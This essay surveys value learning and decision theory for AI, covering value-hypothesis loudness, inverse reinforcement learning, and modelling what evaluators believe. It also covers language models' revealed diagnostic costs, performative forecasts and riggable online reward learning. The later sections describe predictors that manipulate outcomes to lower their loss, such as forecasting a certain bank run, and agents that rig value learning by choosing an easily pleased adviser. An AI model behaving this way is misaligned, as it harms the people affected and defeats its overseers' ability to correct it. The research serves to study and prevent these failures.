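Engineers can also reduce the mismatch while keeping the model closer to the truth. In their survey of 46 papers, Wei and colleagues distinguish three families of methods besides value equivalence. One corrects for differences between the training data and the states the policy will visit, another treats control as inference, and the third trains the model through the planner itself. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, using a classifier trained to distinguish the model's transitions from real ones. The model learns to produce realistic transitions, and the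 policy learns to avoid states where the model is unreliable. This method performed about as well as earlier ones, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

None of these methods can restore information that a model has lost. The doctor's weights were enough to recover the posterior, but knowing the parcels' values does not help recover the true probabilities from model A, because every split of the other 95% between the lawn and the patio gives the same expected value. So the drone needs records of where its parcels landed before it carries bottles.

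## Learning what is valuable from choices that mix belief and desire

The drone's owners could tell it that the next cargo was glass and how bad a breakage would be. But often nobody can write down the utility function, so an agent has to learn it from what people say and do.

Suppose a kitchen robot gathers mushrooms for a guest. It doesn't know whether a particular mushroom is poisonous or how much the guest would mind being ill.

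### Two unknowns in one loss

Let s be the state of the world and m a hypothesis about what is valuable, with its own utility function u_m. An agent that is unsure of both can choose the action with the highest

EU(a) = Σ P(s, m | evidence) · u_m(a, s), summing over the states s and the value hypotheses m

Suppose a safe mushroom would give the guest 1 unit of pleasure, and illness would subtract either 10 or 100 units, with equal probability. If the mushroom is 5% likely to be poisonous whichever figure is right, serving it has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.05 × 55 = −1.8, and the robot should throw it away.

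Embedding the utilities in the robot's training is harder, because the weights depend on m. A weighted log loss for the joint problem would be

ℓ(p, s, m) = −w_m(s) · log p(s, m)

where the weight on a poisonous mushroom is 10 or 100, depending on m, and the weight on a safe one is 1. The best report multiplies each P(s, m) by its weight and rescales. The hypothesis that illness costs 100 then gets 80%, although the evidence supports 50%. Applying the weights twice, as the doctor might, would raise this to 98.8%, although the robot has learned nothing about the guest. The report favours the costly hypothesis only because errors would be costly if it were true.

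The robot could instead weight only its predictions about mushrooms, averaging the weights over m, but it would first have to learn P(m | s) from an unweighted loss. It can't safely take the weights from its current best guess either. If it guesses that guests don't mind being ill, poisonous mushrooms get a weight of zero. The robot then doesn't learn which mushrooms are poisonous or how guests react to eating them, and it needs those reactions to correct its guess.

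Iterative value-aware learning has a similar loop between its model and its value estimate, but observed rewards keep correcting the estimate. The kitchen robot never observes the guest's utility directly, so its loop could settle on almost any estimate. Separation avoids the loop because a strictly proper loss over pairs of s and m doesn't require utilities. The robot uses utilities only when it chooses, and using them there raises a different problem.

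### The scale of a value hypothesis

Multiplying a utility function by 100 does not change the preferences it represents, but it does matter when an agent averages over several utility functions. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the guest prefers mushrooms to berries. Someone has written the mushroom hypothesis with utilities of 1 and 0, and the berry hypothesis with utilities of 100 and 0.

| | Mushrooms | Berries |
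|---|---|---|
| Guest prefers mushrooms (90%) | 1 | 0 |
| Guest prefers berries (10%) | 0 | 100 |
| Expected utility | 0.9 | 10 |

The robot serves berries, and would keep serving them until it was more than 99% sure that the guest preferred mushrooms. If the 100 had been a 1, it would have served mushrooms. The same factor would dominate a weighted loss, where errors that matter to berry-lovers would count 100 times as much as those that matter to mushroom-lovers.

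Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) analyse this problem in *Loudness*, a short note written after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their model, each possible world has facts and a "morality", a set of preferences the agent should follow if that world is the real one. The agent picks a strategy, a plan covering every situation it might meet. Its strategy can affect the outcome but not which morality is correct.

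They write each utility function as a standard version running from 0 to 1, multiplied by a scale, plus a constant:

u_m = scale(m) · norm(u_m) + min(u_m), where scale(m) = max(u_m) − min(u_m)

The constants cannot affect the choice of strategy, because no strategy changes the morality. What remains is an expected utility in which each morality's probability appears only in the product P(m) · scale(m). Rescaled to sum to one, these products are the *loudness* of each morality:

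L(m) = P(m) · scale(m) / Σ P(m′) · scale(m′), summing over the moralities m′

For the guest, mushrooms have a loudness of 0.9/10.9, or 8%, and berries 92%. This is the same kind of tilt that turned the doctor's 5% into 84%, applied here to whole utility functions. Every world with the same morality gets the same factor, so the probabilities of the facts given each morality don't change. As with the doctor's tilt, updating on evidence leaves the weights unchanged, so the robot would switch to mushrooms after any evidence more than 11 times as likely to come from a guest who prefers mushrooms as from one who prefers berries.

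So a designer who chooses both a probability and a scale for every morality specifies more than the decisions depend on. Fallenstein and Stiennon accept that the probabilities still mean something by themselves and that people have sensible intuitions about them, but they doubt that people have comparable intuitions about scales. They cite the philosopher William MacAskill, who argued in 2014 that the strengths of different moral views can often be compared. But they see no canonical basis for saying that the preferences an agent is learning from another's behaviour would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

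One remedy is to give every hypothesis the same range, from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. The robot would then serve mushrooms, but the ranges depend on which outcomes are listed. Suppose the list also includes a kitchen fire, with a utility of −99 under the mushroom hypothesis and −1 under the berry hypothesis. After normalising, the gap between the two dishes is 0.01 for a guest who prefers mushrooms and 0.5 for one who prefers berries. The expected gains are then 0.009 for mushrooms and 0.05 for berries, so the robot serves berries, even though neither dish could start a fire. The method also gives the preferences of a guest who hardly cares about anything as much weight as anyone's, and it fails if a utility function has no upper or lower limit.

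Another remedy is to pick something that has the same value under every hypothesis and use it as the unit. The −1.8 above came from treating the pleasure of eating a mushroom this way. If illness is equally likely to be 10 or 100 times as bad as the pleasure is good, it is 55 times as bad on average, and the robot should serve any mushroom less than 1.8% likely to be poisonous. If illness is the unit instead, the pleasure is worth 1/10 or 1/100 of it, which averages 0.055, and the limit rises to 5.2%. The robot would therefore throw away a mushroom with a 3% chance of being poisonous if pleasure is the unit, but serve it if illness is. Money would be an equally arbitrary unit, for the same reason that Schervish's example gave different answers in dollars and euros.

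Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest choosing the loudnesses directly. That is more honest than hiding the choice in a scale, but we cannot tell from any record of outcomes that a loudness was wrong, because its value depends on the normalisation as well as the evidence.

The problem shrinks as the agent learns, and once a single hypothesis is left, its scale makes no difference. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that a society whose members have conflicting interests cannot discover which of them is "right", whereas an agent unsure of its values can ask. With both hypotheses on a scale of 1, asking the guest raises the expected utility from 0.9 to 1, so the robot should ask if the question itself reduces utility by less than 0.1. With the berries at 100, the gain from asking is 0.9. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that puts the preferences it has inferred into words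 and identifies the features of a task on which it needs more guidance.

### A refused mushroom

Guests can't always say what they want, so an agent may have to infer it from what they choose. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this field and its older counterpart in economics. Both fields assume that people act to maximise expected reward, with some randomness, and in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

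Suppose the guest picks up a mushroom and puts it back. Let q be the probability of poison in the guest's own mind, and c the cost of illness in units of the pleasure of eating. The guest refuses when

q · c > 1 − q

Suppose eating a safe mushroom has a value of 1. A guest who thinks the mushroom is 10% likely to be poisonous, and that poisoning would be a loss of 10, refuses it because the expected loss of 1 exceeds the expected gain of 0.9. A guest who puts the chance at 1% and the loss at 100 also refuses, because the expected loss is again 1 and the expected gain is 0.99.

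The refusal still gives the robot information about q and c jointly. If q is either 10% or 1% and c is either 10 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely at first, the refusal rules out only the combination of q = 1% and c = 10. The probability that c is 100 therefore rises from a half to two thirds. If the robot then learns that the guest thought the mushroom almost certainly safe (q = 1%), it can conclude that c is 100. Belief and cost were independent before the refusal, but afterwards evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

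| Offer | Guest with 10% and 10 | Guest with 1% and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The mushroom | refuses | refuses |
| The mushroom, after passing a test that catches half of all poisonous ones | eats | eats |
| A mushroom from a batch known to be 2% poisonous | eats | refuses |
| A 5-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the first mushroom is poisonous | buys | declines |

Testing the mushroom doesn't help, because the result multiplies both guests' odds by the same factor. The last two offers work because each fixes one of the unknowns. The batch fixes the probability, so the guest's choice reveals how much they dislike the bad outcome. The ticket fixes the stake, so the choice reveals the probability they assign, assuming a dollar is worth about as much to them either way.

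An observer who only wants to predict what the guest will do with more mushrooms of the same kind can ignore the distinction, but it matters when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied too little to show what a cut would do. Economists used Danish buyers' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then used those preferences to predict that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would leave most people better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the corresponding gap in an observer's knowledge of an agent's world model, and which actions the agent might take in new conditions, given all the world models that fit its past behaviour.

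Much of the work on inference from behaviour avoids this difficulty by making simplifying assumptions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the joint posterior over a person's goal and successive beliefs, given their actions, but then assumes that the person knows the state of the environment, which leaves only the goal and the state to infer. People who are still learning are harder to interpret. A guest who refuses mushrooms in May and eats them in June may have come to like them, or may have learned from a field guide that they are safe. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a learner who starts out acting badly and improves, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove guarantees for some methods of recovering the learner's reward, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

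### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

The batch and the ticket separate the guests only if both act sensibly on what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the person's policy π exactly, meaning what they would do in every situation, and looks for pairs with

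p(R) = π

Any reward function will pass, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. For the guest, the possible explanations include these:

| What the guest wants | How the guest plans |
|---|---|
| Good food and no illness | roughly sensibly |
| Nothing at all | follows a fixed list of responses |
| To do exactly what they do | takes whichever action is rewarded at once |
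| Illness and bad food | picks what a sensible planner would pick for someone with the opposite wants |

All of these explanations predict the same response to every offer of a batch or a ticket, so no offer can separate them. They differ only in what the robot should do for the guest. If the last one were right, the robot would help the guest most by serving the poisonous mushrooms. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an agent does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

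When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying p to R takes very little extra code and yields π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can build the second or third explanation from π, so both are only slightly longer than π and among the simplest that fit. The sensible explanation and its reverse are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes two minus signs, one on the reward and one inside the planner.

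The sensible explanation, they argue, is probably much longer than the shortest possible one. It has to specify how far each of the guest's choices departs from what would be best for them, which the choices alone do not determine. Experiments have found, for instance, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A full explanation would need to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

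Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last step informally and label it a conjecture. The proofs also depend on the programming language being "reasonable", since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program. But the reversed pair makes their point without the conjecture. To exclude it, the observer has to assume something like "people get what they want more often than its opposite". They call such assumptions *normative*, because no observation of behaviour could establish them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The theorem leaves room for inferring values, but it shows that some of the premises have to come from outside the data.

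### Learning the mistaken belief first

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) adopts one such premise, that people act nearly optimally given their own beliefs about how the world works. A driver who skids off an icy road presumably wanted to stay on it but misjudged the ice. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver knew the real dynamics, so it would infer that skidding had some value to the driver.

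Their method first watches a person do tasks whose rewards are known. It looks for the *internal dynamics* T, the person's own beliefs about what each action leads to, that make the observed actions most probable. The actions follow the exponential rule from control as inference:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = E_T[r + γ · V(next state)]

Once T is known, the method can infer the person's rewards on new tasks. Similarly, one could offer the guest tickets with known payoffs before interpreting a refusal.

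A single known task isn't enough to infer what the person believes about their actions, because if they always head for the same target, the data fit a belief that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the person expects only results that some action could really produce.

They tested the method on simulated users whose internal dynamics were badly wrong. Learning the internal dynamics first led to accurate rewards, whereas assuming that the users knew the real dynamics led to wrong ones. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as one would expect if choices reveal mainly the combination of the two.

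Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The internal dynamics that best explained their play were slower than those of the real game. A program then worked out where each player expected a button to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

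Nobody could compare the inferred beliefs with the players' real ones, so the better landings are indirect evidence that the inferences were accurate. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft might be easier to land whatever the player believed. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed. For continuous tasks it described them with at most seven numbers, far fewer than a guest's beliefs about mushrooms would need.

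### Feedback on what the evaluator believes happened

People also reveal their values by rating what an AI system has done, and their ratings depend on what they think it did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A program that assumes the evaluators saw correctly learns that hovering near a ball is good.

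Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed. They describe behaviour by a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that the evaluator gives each feature f a fixed value R(f):

true value = Σ (actual strength of f) · R(f)
feedback = Σ (strength of f that the evaluator perceives) · R(f)

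If the program knows what the evaluator perceives, it can solve the second equation for R and use the answer in the first.

One of their examples is an evaluator of computer code who cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. Suppose working code is worth 2 to this evaluator and a security hole is worth −5. One sample works but has a hole that the evaluator overlooks, so the evaluator gives it a 2. If no other sample has a hole, a program that assumes the evaluator sees everything will infer that holes are harmless. A program that models the evaluator's beliefs will instead infer that the feedback is consistent with any value for holes, even a positive one, and that more data is needed.

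Adding a similar sample in which the evaluator spots the hole and gives a −3 lets the second program solve for the correct −5. The first program has two samples with the same features but ratings of 2 and −3, so a least-squares fit would put the value of a hole at −2.5, half the real penalty.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are weighted sums of the features that the evaluator perceives in the samples. The inference can therefore still work when the evaluator misreads some samples, as long as the program can identify which ones. This condition is hard to meet because someone or something has to find the holes that the evaluator misses.

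They relax it by showing that a more general belief model also works, if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a language model's internal representations, perhaps after prompting the language model to think like a typical human evaluator. They have not tested this, and they describe imitating the evaluator's beliefs as the most speculative part of the proposal.

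### The costs implied by a language model's diagnoses

The same methods can be turned on AI systems. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked language models to diagnose a patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They then looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions, assuming that

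P(decision) ∝ exp(−expected cost)

We can recover only the ratios of the costs, because doubling every cost has the same effect as making the model's choices less random.

The study covered four medical problems and three models released in 2025: GPT-5 at two settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The fitted costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. The cost ratios that the models reported themselves matched only 24% to 60%. Part of the good fit may come from cases where a model deferred almost every time, since any low enough cost of deferral would explain those decisions.

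Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the implied ratios in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes the wrong way. If beliefs and costs were separate inside the model, telling it the true probability should have improved its decisions by the amount that the old costs implied, but the predicted and actual improvements had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26). When Yamin and colleagues also let the costs change, the correlation rose to 0.75, though the new costs came from the same decisions they were used to predict, which favours a good fit. When given an explicit probability, the models behaved as if deferring had become more costly.

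All of this depends on the agent basing its decision on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in two ways, neither of which requires knowing the agent's utilities. First, among patients for whom the agent states the same probability, its decisions should not help predict who is actually ill. Second, as the stated probability rises, its choices should shift steadily towards actions that are better for ill patients. Models failed the first test, so they acted on information they did not state, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

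A tilted belief can pass both tests. The tilted doctor's reports, with their cutoff of 50%, contain all of the doctor's information, and treatment becomes more likely as they rise. An analyst who took these reports for beliefs would infer that the doctor minds a missed case and a false alarm equally, when the doctor actually minds a missed case 99 times as much. In the study of costs, random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical ratios by no more than 2.5%, but a consistent tilt would not average out. As before, exposing the tilt requires a record of how often patients turn out to be ill.

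### Correcting each design

Suppose the kitchen robot has assumed for a year that illness carries a loss of 10, and the household wants to correct that number. The robot might have a calibrated world model and an explicit list of value hypotheses with probabilities. Or it might have a single score for each mushroom, which training shaped to produce good decisions when the loss from illness is 10.

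| Correction | Calibrated model and value hypotheses | One embedded score |
|---|---|---|
| Illness costs 100 | lowers the limit for serving from 9% to 1% | multiplies the odds by ten if the score is a tilted probability with known weights, otherwise retrains |
| Rare species should stay in the wood | adds a utility for rarity and uses what it knows about species | has to learn to recognise them if its training ignored them |
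| The brown ones are safe | changes a probability | lowers the score of brown mushrooms |
| "You should have served that one" | considers both a lower risk and a lower cost | lowers the score |

Even the first correction may be difficult for the embedded robot. If it was trained on the loss from its decisions, its training did not reward distinguishing mushrooms with a 0.5% chance of being poisonous from those with a 3% chance, since it served both. Under the new loss it should serve only the first kind, and adjusting the score cannot separate the two kinds.

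The complaint in the last row is ambiguous in the same way as the guest's refusal. The household may know that the mushroom was harmless, or may mind illness less than the robot supposed. A robot with separate hypotheses can ask which is true, or wait for evidence such as a choice from a batch with a known risk. The embedded robot can only lower a score. If the complaint was about a safe mushroom and the lower score spreads to similar ones, the robot may start serving mushrooms that are dangerous.

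Explicit uncertainty has limits too. A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the household says, so the robot can only learn values that someone listed or gave it a way to construct. Before the household corrects it, its decisions depend on the utility scale each hypothesis uses. It also needs a world model broad enough to cover things that don't yet matter to anyone, which is a poor use of limited capacity if the robot's task will never change.

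The shift in the language models' implied costs suggests that listing probabilities and costs separately in a prompt isn't enough to get the first design. A hospital that wanted that design could take only the probability from the model and apply the costs in a few lines of ordinary code. It would still have to check the probabilities against outcomes and find out what its patients really minded. Fallenstein and Stiennon's model makes the second task easier than it may be in practice, because it assumes that the agent's actions can't change which values are correct.

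## When the agent can influence what it is learning about

Many predictors affect what they predict. A program that decides which patients to remind about a vaccination affects how many of them fall ill, and a newspaper that forecasts a bank run may start one.

### A cost of error is not a dislike of the outcome

Suppose a program predicts who will fall ill and also sends the reminders, and its designers train both on the same loss. Some error is unavoidable, and it averages 0.2 per patient before weighting. Errors about patients who fall ill count 99 times as much as errors about the rest. If a share s of the patients fall ill, the average loss is

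0.2 × [99s + (1 − s)]

This comes to 2.16 when 10% fall ill and 1.18 when 5% do. Each illness prevented lowers the total loss by 0.2 × 98 = 19.6, so training favours reminders that keep people healthy. An observer would probably conclude that the program values health.

The resemblance to maximising utility depends on the program's errors, which can change while patients mind being ill just as much. If the average error is e₁ for patients who fall ill and e₀ for the others, preventing an illness reduces the program's loss by 99e₁ − e₀. A perfect test would reduce both errors to zero, so the program would have no reason to send another reminder. A test that removed only the errors for patients who fall ill would make the reduction −0.2, so the program's loss would be slightly lower if more people fell ill.

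Fixing the error at 0.2 is also a simplification, because the unavoidable loss depends on how uncertain each case is. The table gives the lowest expected loss under log loss with weights of 99 and 1.

| Probability that the patient falls ill | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 1.37 |
| 5% | 2.60 |
| 22% | 3.39 |
| 50% | 2.80 |
| 90% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0 |

The expected loss is highest when the patient's chance of falling ill is about 22%. Below that, the program can lower the loss by making the patient healthier. Above it, a small change lowers the loss only if it makes illness more likely. For a patient with a 50% chance of falling ill, cutting the chance to 22% would raise the expected loss, while raising it to 90% would remove most of the loss. Without weights, the peak is at 50%, so the factor of 99, which was supposed to express how serious illness is, widens the range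 in which the program can lower its loss by making illness more likely.

Scoring the program on its decisions instead doesn't solve the problem. With penalties of 99 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, a treated case and an untreated healthy patient both score zero, so the score favours neither. With rewards of 99 for treating a case and 1 for leaving a healthy patient untreated, a program that could cause pneumonia and then treat it would score 98 more per patient than by leaving the patient healthy. The rewards are equivalent to the penalties only if no action affects who has pneumonia.

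A designer who wants the program to prevent illness has to penalise illness separately, for example by adding 100 to the loss whenever a patient falls ill, whatever the program predicted. The penalty doesn't change which report is best for a given patient, but it means that keeping patients healthy lowers the loss even when the program can predict illness perfectly.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

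A forecast is *performative* if it affects the outcome it is about. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect with a function f, where f(p) is the chance of the event if the forecaster reports p. An accurate report satisfies f(p) = p, which makes it a *fixed point* of f.

Suppose the concert organiser hires a forecaster to publish the chance that the concert will sell out. People like popular concerts, so a higher forecast sells more tickets:

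f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p

The only accurate forecast is 60%. Under squared error, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Forecasting 65% raises the chance of selling out to 61.25% and lowers the expected loss to 0.2388. The forecaster therefore does better by exaggerating, even though squared error is strictly proper.

Two effects pull in different directions here. Near 60%, a small exaggeration costs very little in accuracy, because the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the gap. But it immediately moves the outcome further from an even chance, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The best report under squared error, unless it is 0% or 100%, satisfies

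p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½)

where f′ is the slope of f. The gap vanishes only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly one half. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the essay that grew into the paper, compares the forecaster to a trader who has bought many securities that each pay a dollar if the event happens. The trader now has a stake in the event, and will overpay for a few more securities if buying them makes it likelier.

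Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an inaccurate forecast in this way, even when exactly one accurate forecast exists. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had also shown that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. In 948 simulated problems with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best report and the probabilities it led to was 0.10. The forecaster had a lot of influence in those problems. A single forecast seldom does, and the error shrinks as the influence shrinks. For a yes-or-no event, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f under squared error, and at most about 0.22 times that slope under log loss.

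When there are several accurate forecasts, the forecaster's choice among them can matter more than the error. In the bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate.

| Forecast of a bank run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
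| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

If a newspaper's program were trained to minimise squared error and could predict the effect of its own forecasts, it would announce that a run on the bank was certain. Under log loss it would forecast about 97%, with much the same effect on the bank. Neither objective includes harming the bank, but a run that almost everyone expects is easier to predict than one that might or might not happen.

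The loss can also favour one outcome directly. The essay gives a strictly proper rule that always rewards making the event more likely: squared error, with 1 subtracted if the event happens. The subtracted term is the designer's extra term for illness with the sign reversed. A proper loss can therefore contain a utility function, which has no effect until the forecaster can influence the outcome.

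### Taking away the reward for influence

Choosing a different proper loss helps only a little. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct losses under which the best report is as close to accurate as the designer likes. But the stakes in these losses vary enormously across probabilities, so a program might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the error arbitrarily small.

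Changing the training works better. Instead of letting the program optimise its report and the outcome together, the designer can hold the outcome fixed while the program adjusts its report, then observe the new outcome and repeat. If a concert forecast starts at 30%, the actual chance becomes 52.5%. The program then reports 52.5%, which moves the chance to 58.1%, then 59.5%, until both settle at 60%. The forecast ends up accurate, and the program never gains from moving the outcome. The bank is still in some danger, because a forecast that starts just below 60% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts just above drifts up to 90%. Whether the bank survives therefore depends on where training began, but this is still an improvement on a program that aims for the run.

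Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. A forecast of 80% therefore prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of 20% lets it happen. Their remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with distancing (0%) and without it (100%), which are both correct whatever the policymakers do. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the policy. If an alarming forecast also persuaded people to stay at home voluntarily, the conditional forecasts would depend on what the forecaster said, and might again have no correct answer.

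Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new incentive to lie, because only one policy is ever tried. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 50% with distancing and 90% without. An honest forecaster leads policymakers to choose distancing, and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who says 95% with distancing and 90% without leads them to skip it, and has an expected squared error of 0.09. The false 95% forecast is never scored, because nobody finds out what would have happened with distancing.

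Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules fail in general here. Their solution is to score the forecaster by the decision-maker's utility plus a suitably scaled proper score. If avoiding an outbreak is worth 1, the honest forecast now gets 0.5 from the utility part and the dishonest one gets 0.1. This method deliberately embeds the utility in the score, and it works only if the decision-maker can state the utility correctly.

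*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids that requirement by rewarding each predictor for its accuracy minus its rival's. If one predictor lies about distancing and the policymakers skip it, both predictors report 90% and score equally, so the liar gains nothing. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer the outcome. Models that had already learned to steer it stopped faster under this training than when the experimenters only removed the reward for steering.

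### Choosing whom to ask about values

An agent that learns its goals while pursuing them has a similar temptation, since some goals are easier to achieve than others. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process by the probability it gives each reward function R after a history of actions and observations. They call the process *uninfluenceable* if those probabilities have the form

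P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) · P(world | history), summing over the possible worlds

The right reward function then depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. So the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probability, is the same whatever the agent plans to do, just as the posteriors in the hospital example had to average to the prior. A learning process is *riggable* if that average depends on what the agent does.

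In their example, a child is deciding between banking and medicine, and will adopt whichever career is recommended by the first parent they ask. Banking gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and medicine gives a reward of 1 if medicine is the right goal.

| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent changes | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability | nothing | uninfluenceable |
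| Each says either, with equal probability and independently | the answer in some worlds, but not the odds | influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | the answer | riggable |

In the last row the child isn't learning anything. Suppose that asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. A child who maximises expected reward still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse by the standards of both banking and medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions would lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty under every one of them.

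They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where each step had a penalty of 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither, stayed undecided and went for the banker's money. Its expected reward was 4.9 by its own uncertain standard and −0.1 by the correct one. When the four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, it asked the father because he was nearer. It earned 5.2 by its own standard but only 2.45 by the mother's.

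The second of these failures came from a process that wasn't riggable, so being unriggable is not enough to prevent them. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess and gives it the goal of that colour winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it gets the goal of white winning when it plays black, and the reverse. Each goal is still equally likely, but the agent now always wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to arrange. Putting the goals on a common scale would not help, since both already run from 0 to 1.

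Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix this by defining the right goal by what *would* have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on. On the grid, the default policy was to ask the mother, and the agents trained this way earned 0.9 and 5.0 by her standard in the two cases above.

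This protection makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose a household wants to correct its kitchen robot's estimate of how bad illness is. If the robot treats the correction as evidence about a fixed fact, it gains nothing by provoking or preventing the correction, but someone has to specify in advance what that fact is and how the household's words count as evidence about it. If the robot instead treats whatever the household last said as correct by definition, it may learn to ask whichever family member is easiest to please.

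### Wishful thinking inside one agent

An agent's own beliefs can be performative as well. Suppose a runner's chance of finishing a marathon in under four hours is 0.45 + 0.25p, where p is her confidence that she will. The accurate belief is 60%, but complete confidence would raise her chance to 70%, so she should be completely confident if all she wants is to finish in time.

This is about the strongest case for letting goals shape predictions. But she also uses the belief to make other decisions, such as how much to bet on herself or whether to carry extra water, and overconfidence could make those decisions worse. If she can act confidently during the race while keeping an accurate estimate for everything else, she gets both benefits. Someone who can't separate the two faces a trade-off, and may do better with some overconfidence.

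The argument for strict separation concerns planning in general. A planner imagines possible futures and picks an action that leads to good ones. If its goals affect what it imagines, it may judge bad futures improbable or stop exploring them, and so be unprepared when one happens. It may also miss a good plan that begins with something unpleasant. The recommended alternative is to simulate the future impartially, use goals only to make the current choice, and leave later choices until the planner knows more. The evidence for this advice is mostly people's experience of themselves and others, but the agent that planned by assuming success also failed because its goal affected the futures it imagined.

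The advice is hard to follow because the future includes the planner's own choices. The organiser would book a large hall if she expected to get a famous singer, and would pursue the singer if she expected to have the large hall. She can't finish predicting before she starts deciding, because what she predicts about one choice depends on what she decides about the other. In principle she can use conditional forecasts, as the policymakers did, to estimate how well each combination would turn out. But ten such yes-or-no choices make 1,024 combinations, so in practice she will treat some plans as settled while she works on others. She can do this without distorting anything, provided she remembers that "we will have the large hall" is a plan and stays willing to drop it.

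*On Goal-Models* suggests that people hold conceptions of themselves, such as "I'm successful", and maintain them partly by choosing goals and plans that fit, and partly by avoiding evidence against them. The essay sees a benefit in these self-conceptions, since people who share an identity can act together without working out a joint plan, but problems begin when people avoid the evidence.

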